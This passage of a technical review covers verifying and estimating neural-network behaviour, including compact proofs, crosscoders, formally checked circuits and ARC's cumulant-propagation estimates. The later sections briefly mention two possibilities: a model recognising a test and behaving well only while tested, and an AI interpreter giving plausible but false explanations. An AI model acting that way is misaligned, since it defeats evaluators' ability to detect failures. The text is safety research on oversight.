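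By a rough calculation, this factor grows with width. When d terms of similar size have random signs, their sum is typically about √d times the size of one term, but it can be as large as d times. A worst-case bound therefore overstates the result of each multiplication by a factor of about √d. Three multiplications at width 32 give a factor of about 180, which is comparable to the 54 in the example, though larger. At width 1,024 the factor would be about 33,000. Structureless error thus loosens bounds in wide networks for the same reason that interval arithmetic does.

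Depth makes the problem worse. In a single attention layer, a prover can always fall back on multiplying the matrices. Nonlinear units between layers remove this option, because the prover would also have to consider the ways in which they could respond. If each layer can stretch an existing error by a factor K and adds a new error e, the bound after L layers is

e·(1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1)).

With e = 0.01 and K = 2, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and about 10,000 after twenty. The slides by Gross and colleagues list exponential growth with depth as an open problem.

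One remedy is to fine-tune the network to remove useless noise, but this can't remove all noise, because what is noise for one computation may be essential to another. Gross gave Filan the example of random directions in a high-dimensional space, which are nearly always almost perpendicular. Checking this directly requires comparing every pair, which is about 8.6 billion pairs for the dictionary of 131,072 features that Ladner and Althoff verified. It might be possible to replace the random directions with systematically chosen ones whose overlap is known from their construction. The other option is to assume that the noise averages out, which gives an estimate instead of a proof.

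Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why errors don't compound. If so, better interpretability tools won't be enough to produce short worst-case proofs for the networks that developers train today.

### Modular addition as numerical integration

The largest-of-four networks have no MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, the nonlinear part that contains most of the parameters in a typical transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended compact proofs to such a layer. The network it studied adds two numbers modulo 59, which means totals wrap around to 0 at 59, so 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the layer's 512 hidden ReLU units, but could confirm what the layer did only by trying every input.

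Most units respond mainly to one frequency k, measured in multiples of 2π/59. For inputs a and b, a unit with phase φ produces a value proportional to ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)]. It adds this value to the score of answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ). If the phases are spread around the circle, adding up the units approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

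where φ runs from −π to π. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each unit acts like one rectangle in an approximation to the area under a curve.

This explanation gives a short proof that bounds the error. Yip and colleagues split each ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to handle exactly, and an absolute-value part. In the absolute-value part, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so each rectangle's width and position limit its error. A single sum over the units covers every a, b and c at once. The proved bounds on relative error were between 48% and 70% for the network's four main frequencies, while the true error was 3 to 5%. The proof shows that the explanation captures a substantial part of what the layer does, but it does not certify the network's accuracy.

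In principle, this bound improves with width. If M units share a frequency and their phases are evenly spaced, the rectangles become narrower as M grows, and the bound on their total error is 2π²/M. Doubling the width would halve the bound and only double the computation the proof requires. However, all the networks had the same width, and the phases in the main one were far from evenly spaced, with gaps averaging 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049. Nobody has shown that training would space the phases more evenly in a wider layer.

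The explanation also did not fit every network. Of 151 networks with different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all the units examined. In those 100 networks, the approximation was accurate for 82% of the main frequencies, and the median proved error bound there was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

### Explanations that fit only half the networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, certified accuracy for networks with a nonlinear layer. They trained 100 networks to combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

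Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. This network treats all inputs symmetrically, so running it once gives the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others on every input. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. It certifies an input if the margin is larger than that bound.

With m hidden units and G possible reorderings, the computation needed for the proof grows as mG², compared with mG³ for brute force. At the size tested, the proof took 0.75 seconds and brute force took 2.2, so the proof was only about three times faster.

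All the networks were 100% accurate, but the proof certified at least 95% accuracy for only 45 of them and certified nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not follow the explanation. The 55 networks without such deviations had an average certified accuracy of 91.7%. A proof based on an older explanation of the same task, which correctly describes some properties of individual units, certified 0% for every network.

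Proofs can therefore expose gaps that ordinary accuracy tests miss. But they are fragile as certificates, because a new random seed can produce an equally accurate network that needs a different proof. A failed proof is also weaker evidence than a successful one, since the older explanation may be partly right and its bound may have failed because the proof's assumptions were too pessimistic.

### Crosscoders as a way to automate proofs

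Researchers wrote each of these proof strategies by hand for a single task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general method that starts from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on many layers at once. For each input, the crosscoder gives a short list of active features that approximately reconstruct the model's internal vectors at every layer.

1. Record the active features for every example in a dataset. This requires running the model on the whole dataset, but only to find the proof, not to check it.
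2. Reconstruct the last layer's output from the features and calculate its loss.
3. Bound the difference between the reconstruction and the real model, one layer at a time. At each layer, the old error grows by up to the layer's stretch factor and a new error is added.
4. Split the new error into the separate effects of individual features and the effects of features interacting. Calculations for the separate effects can be reused across examples.

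The recipe saves work only if interactions between features are small. Gross told Filan that checking every pair of features would take about as much compute as one run of the model multiplied by the square of the number of features. The resulting guarantee covers the loss on the recorded dataset, so extending it to new text would require a separate generalization bound.

In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at each MLP unit accounted for on average 30% of the total size of the features' contributions. Penalizing interactions while training the crosscoder raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, or to 92% with a 25% increase in reconstruction error. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit in the middle layer preserved 63% of the reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for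 a standard crosscoder.

The trade-off looked similar across Pythia models spanning three orders of magnitude in size, so concentrating the computation in a few features does not seem to get harder with scale. However, *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports non-vacuous bounds only for single MLP layers. Its bounds for the whole model are vacuous, and the method is still incomplete for attention and normalization layers. Reconstruction quality also fell sharply with depth, from over 90% of the layer's contribution in the first layer to 13% in the last.

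### Circuits with provable guarantees

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that reproduces the full network's behaviour on some task. They usually test a candidate on sampled inputs while fixing the rest of the network at constant values. A circuit that passes may still behave differently from the full network when the input changes slightly.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) feed the same input to the full network and to a copy that contains only the circuit. They then use a formal verifier, α,β-CROWN, to check whether the two outputs provably stay within a set tolerance of each other throughout a region. To find the circuit, their algorithm starts with the full network and goes through the components one by one, removing each if the proof still succeeds without it.

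| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Circuit size, sampled / proved | Time, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 s / 50 min |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 s / 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 s / 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min |

*Average results from Hadad and colleagues. Sizes count neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. All the proved circuits hold throughout the region.*

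The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so most of the sampled circuits seem to have lacked a few necessary components. This is evidence that testing on samples can make an explanation look more reliable than it is.

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to check an explanation, whereas a compact proof uses an explanation to reduce the work of verification. Their method does not shorten verification, because the verifier has to handle the full network and the circuit together. One pass makes one verifier call per component, and repeating it until no single component can be removed can take a number of calls proportional to the square of the number of components. A binary search needs only a logarithmic number of calls but gives a weaker guarantee that the circuit is small. Each call also becomes harder as the network grows, so Hadad and colleagues expect their method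 to scale only as far as verifiers do.

### What AI-written proofs could change

AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs and check them by computer, which removes much of the work of devising a proof strategy and showing that it is sound. Gross and colleagues listed AI proof-writing in their 2024 slides as one way to scale up their approach. But the program still has to run on the network's weights, and its running time depends on how much structure the proof can use. Even a flawless AI-written brute-force proof for 20 numbers would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations to run.

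AI may help more with finding the explanations. Gross argued to Filan that compact proofs give an automated interpreter a target that is hard to game. An AI system can produce a plausible but false description of what a neuron does, whereas a short proof with a tight bound has to reflect something real about the network. Automated search could also produce a separate explanation for each network, which would help when random seeds lead to different mechanisms, but it can't find a short proof if none exists.

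It is also unclear whether humans or AI can explain a large model completely enough for such a proof. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models, and expect the answer to depend largely on whether interpretability scales. Partial explanations can be useful for monitoring a model, but a worst-case proof must allow for the worst possible behavior of everything they leave out.

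Combining methods might therefore be more realistic. Gross suggested to Filan that one could prove what the structured parts of a network do and use random sampling to bound the parts that look like noise. The resulting guarantee would have a small probability of being wrong, like a bound computed from held-out data. Gross had not yet worked out how tight it would be.

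## Estimates that improve with width but are not proofs

One can also estimate the noise-like parts of a network without sampling, by assuming that their terms are unrelated and so cancel as random numbers would. The result is usually much closer to the truth than a worst-case bound, but it is only an estimate because nobody has proved that the terms are unrelated. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, has built a research program around such estimates.

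### The presumption of independence

In 2022, Paul Christiano and colleagues called this approach the "presumption of independence". The method is to treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a relation between them, then revise the estimate to include it.

New information can raise or lower an estimate, but it can only tighten a provable bound. Suppose a network raises an alarm only when two hidden units are both on, and each unit is on for half of all inputs. These facts alone allow any alarm rate from 0 to 50%, so the best provable upper bound is 50%. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of 25%. If we then learn from the weights that the units respond to the same feature with opposite signs, the estimate drops to 0. If we learn instead that one unit copies the other, it rises to 50%.

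### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges estimates that lack a guarantee by comparing them with sampling, which means running the network on N random inputs (N is not the parameter count here) and averaging the outputs. The expected squared error of that average is the variance of a single output divided by N.

The matching sampling principle, from Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), is the conjecture that analyzing a network can always work at least as well. For every architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation of at most about the same length as the weights, such that for every N:

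1. The estimator takes at most about as long as running the network on N inputs.
2. Its expected squared error is no larger than that of N random samples.
3. It is mechanistic.

An explanation could succeed just by containing the answer. To prevent this, the full statement splits the input into two parts and requires the average output given a random choice of the first part. A short explanation can't list the answers for every choice.

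Winer (2026) admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the word "mechanistic" has no clear definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator reasons from the network's structure and never assumes that unchecked inputs resemble the ones it has checked. Suppose a simple analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and all the others as 0 until it had a structural reason to change its prediction. Without a clear definition, researchers can use this principle as a guide but can't prove or refute it.

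ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that any difference too large to be chance must have a cause that can be identified in an explanation. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits as input and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple analysis predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The cause may be that several parts of the circuit share inputs, which an explanation could describe. Or it may be that only ten of the bits matter and the 49% is an accident, in which case the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations of those ten.

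Structure can also help an estimator do far better than sampling. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so that its overall probability is 10⁻¹⁸. An estimator that measures the three conditions separately needs roughly 3 million samples, while direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC researchers have estimated the average output of wide, untrained networks more efficiently than sampling does. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n, where n is the width of each layer, not the number of training examples, and L is the number of hidden layers. The method uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs,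 without running the network on any of them.

The method describes the distribution of values in each layer by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The user chooses K, the highest order to track. With K = 2, the procedure is as follows.

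1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
2. At each weight matrix W, replace the vector of means μ by Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ by WΣWᵀ. This step is exact if μ and Σ are.
3. At each ReLU layer, treat the incoming values as jointly Gaussian and calculate the means, variances and covariances of the outputs.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and return its means.

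Step 3 is where the approximation comes in. Suppose a unit's input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let t = μ/σ. Write φ for the standard normal density and Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, which here is the share of inputs for which the unit is on. Then

new mean m = μΦ(t) + σφ(t),

new variance = (μ² + σ²)Φ(t) + μσφ(t) − m²,

new covariance of units i and j ≈ old covariance × Φ(tᵢ) × Φ(tⱼ).

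For example, let two units receive x₁ and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian inputs. Before the ReLU, both units have mean 0 and variance 1, with covariance 0.6. After it, each has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. Each unit is active half the time, so their covariance after the ReLU is about 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

If a unit in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first, its input has mean 0 and variance 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.38. If that input were Gaussian, the unit's average output after its ReLU would be 0.40 × √0.38, or about 0.25.

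| What the calculation includes | Average output |
|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 0.33 |
| Approximate covariance, as above | 0.25 |
| Exact covariance | 0.23 |
| True value | 0.18 |

*Calculated for the two-unit example.*

Each relation added to the calculation brings the estimate closer to the true value. Some error remains because the difference between the two outputs isn't Gaussian. It is zero whenever both units are off, which happens for about a third of inputs. Including higher cumulants can correct for this.

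### Why width helps

In a wide layer, each unit adds up hundreds of outputs from the layer before, so its input is much closer to Gaussian than in the example. The covariance approximation also improves. It is the first term of a series that comes from a Hermite expansion, which writes the activation function as a sum of polynomials chosen so that different ones are uncorrelated under a Gaussian. For an activation function f,

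Cov(f(zᵢ), f(zⱼ)) = Σₖ aₖ(i) aₖ(j) Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)^k / k!, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

where aₖ(i) is the average k-th derivative of f at unit i. For ReLU, a₁ is Φ(t), which gives the rule above.

Two different units in a random network typically have a covariance of around 1/√n, so later terms in the series shrink quickly with width. In the two-unit example, keeping only the first term makes the covariance 16% too small. With a correlation of 1/16, which is typical at width 256, the error is 2%.

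This does not work for the variance of a single unit, because a unit's covariance with itself does not shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances separately and treat repeated units in higher cumulants similarly. When they removed this treatment and a related correction, the estimates stopped improving with width.

Step 2 multiplies n × n matrices, which takes about as much computation as running the network on a few times n samples. The squared error falls as 1/n², but sampling needs about n² samples to reach that level. More generally, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of order 1/n^K.

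### What the theorems cover

Let ε² be the target mean squared error. For a network of width n, sampling needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or on the order of n²/ε² operations in total. Wu and colleagues prove that their basic method can match this total. A version that stores the higher cumulants more compactly needs only on the order of n/ε² operations, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². At fixed depth, its advantage over sampling therefore grows in proportion to the width.

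The theorems assume polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect the results to extend to other functions. The theorems also leave the constants unspecified, so they give no figure for the error at width 256 or any other width.

Most importantly, the error is an average over random weights. If someone proved that the mean squared error was at most one millionth of the output's variance, Markov's inequality would guarantee an error below 1% of the output's standard deviation for at least 99% of random networks. That guarantee would not apply to a trained network, because training does not pick weights at random.

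Depth also weakens the method. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, divided by the variance of a single output, is at most a constant times

(L/n)^K.

If this is right, doubling the width offsets doubling the depth, so the estimate does not improve with size when depth and width grow in proportion. The error from sampling does not depend on depth.

### Experiments and a contest

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. To approximate the true averages, Wu and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of their method had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was typically 10 to 100 times lower, and in some cases over 100 times lower. With eight layers, the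 method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes increased the error.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers did not optimize the code for the hardware.

In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, offered prizes for better ways to estimate the average outputs of random networks. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. The networks had 8 layers in the warm-up round and 32 in the first phase, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The best entries in that phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).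 The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive.

| Round | Width | Layers | (L/n)³ | Sampling error within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/33,000 | 1/65,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/512 | 1/65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/262,000 | 1/65,000 |

*Squared errors relative to the output variance, calculated from the contest's dimensions and compute budgets. The fourth column leaves out the unknown constant in the conjecture, so only its changes between rounds are meaningful.*

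The outcome of the first phase is unsurprising given the conjectured formula. For K = 3, quadrupling the depth at the same width multiplies the predicted error by 64, while the budget still allows about as many samples as before. Phase 2 closed on October 17, and AIcrowd has promised a report on the final results and methods.

### Estimating rare events

Sampling is least useful for rare failures, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. To test their method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They tracked cumulants up to order 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples.

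With that many samples, sampling does worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation kept its relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, about two in a million. Sampling would need roughly 6 million runs to be as accurate. Cumulant propagation outperformed every alternative tested until the probability was almost 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

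The rare event in this test was an ordinary output becoming unusually large, which happens in a random network when many small contributions add up in the same direction. Low-order cumulants describe such events well. A trained network might fail only when its input contains a specific trigger, and this experiment doesn't show that the method could predict such a failure.

### Why trained networks are harder

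Training can create relations that low-order cumulants don't capture. Suppose X and Y are independent coin tosses with values +1 and −1, and Z is their product. Every pair is independent, so all the covariances are zero. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances would put the probability that all three equal +1 at 1/8. The true probability is 1/4, because Z must be +1 whenever X and Y are. Detecting this relation requires a third-order cumulant. Similar relations among ten variables require a tenth-order one, and tracking every tenth-order cumulant of a wide layer is impossible in practice.

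*AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, shows how quickly the difficulty appears. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one by one and then give the position of the second-largest.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
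| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not competitive with sampling |

*Results from Alignment Research Center.*

The 10-parameter network divides the plane of possible inputs into a few wedges and is linear within each. ARC checked the wedges one at a time and estimated an error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth, so this approach fails for larger networks. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

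In the 432-parameter network, the researchers found hidden units that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. They understood this idea well enough to hand-build a network with 99% accuracy. But they could not explain the dense connections of most of the trained network's 16 hidden units, or account for the errors in their approximations. Running the network on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points without solving either problem.

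By comparison, a random network with four hidden layers of width 256 has about 330,000 weights, and cumulant propagation estimates its average output better than sampling does. Whether this method can estimate a network's behavior therefore depends much more on how training has changed the weights than on how many there are.

### Using the training run

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to find the missing relations by following how they form during training. Its researchers compare the plan to a proof by induction, with the random network as the base case. After each training step, an algorithm would update some "advice" about which higher-order relations to track. The advice could be as long as the network itself and unreadable to humans, because only the estimator has to use it. ARC conjectures that the advice can be produced in at most a constant multiple of the training time.

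The advice could be a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. This would amount to compressing the weights, as in the bounds based on code length, but the Alignment Research Center does not expect the idea to work exactly as stated. In 2025 the group reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer, but it has no method yet for deep trained networks.

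In the complete system Winer describes, the estimator would combine the advice with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and predict the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to lower that prediction. As a first test of training on estimates, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

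The plan also needs a mathematical description of real inputs, such as the messages users send to a chatbot, and a formal definition of catastrophe, neither of which exists.

### Estimates as assurance

The best argument for these estimates is that the alternatives fail for rare, serious behavior in large models. Worst-case proofs become vacuous as errors build up, and sampling misses failures too rare to appear in the sample. A capable model might also recognize a test and behave well during it. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives this as one reason to study a model's internals. An estimate based on the weights does not require the model to show the behavior.

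However, the presumption of independence can lead to underestimating a risk. In the example with three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, the estimate was 10⁻¹⁸. If the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Safety engineers face the same problem when supposedly independent safeguards share a hidden cause of failure.

Testing can't easily reveal such an error. Developers can check estimates against sampling for common events, but agreement there doesn't show that the estimates are right for events too rare to sample. Training against the estimate makes the problem worse, because it favors any change that lowers the predicted risk, including changes that only make the prediction wrong. Winer's plan therefore calls for an estimator that stays accurate during such training, which is a much stronger requirement than accuracy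 on random networks.

An outsider would also have to trust the advice. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that the advice need not be verifiable, since a training process might try many networks and keep one that behaves unusually by chance. No short explanation could prove that this had happened, although a record of the training would show it. Requiring verifiable advice would mean multiplying the time allowed to the estimator by the number of parameters. ARC does not expect this to be feasible for a model with a billion parameters, which would need a billion times more computation.

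Until someone solves these problems, a high estimate is more useful than a low one. If the estimated risk is high, developers can search for an input that triggers the failure, and finding one confirms that the failure can happen. They have no similar way to confirm a low estimate, so it can't replace a certificate.
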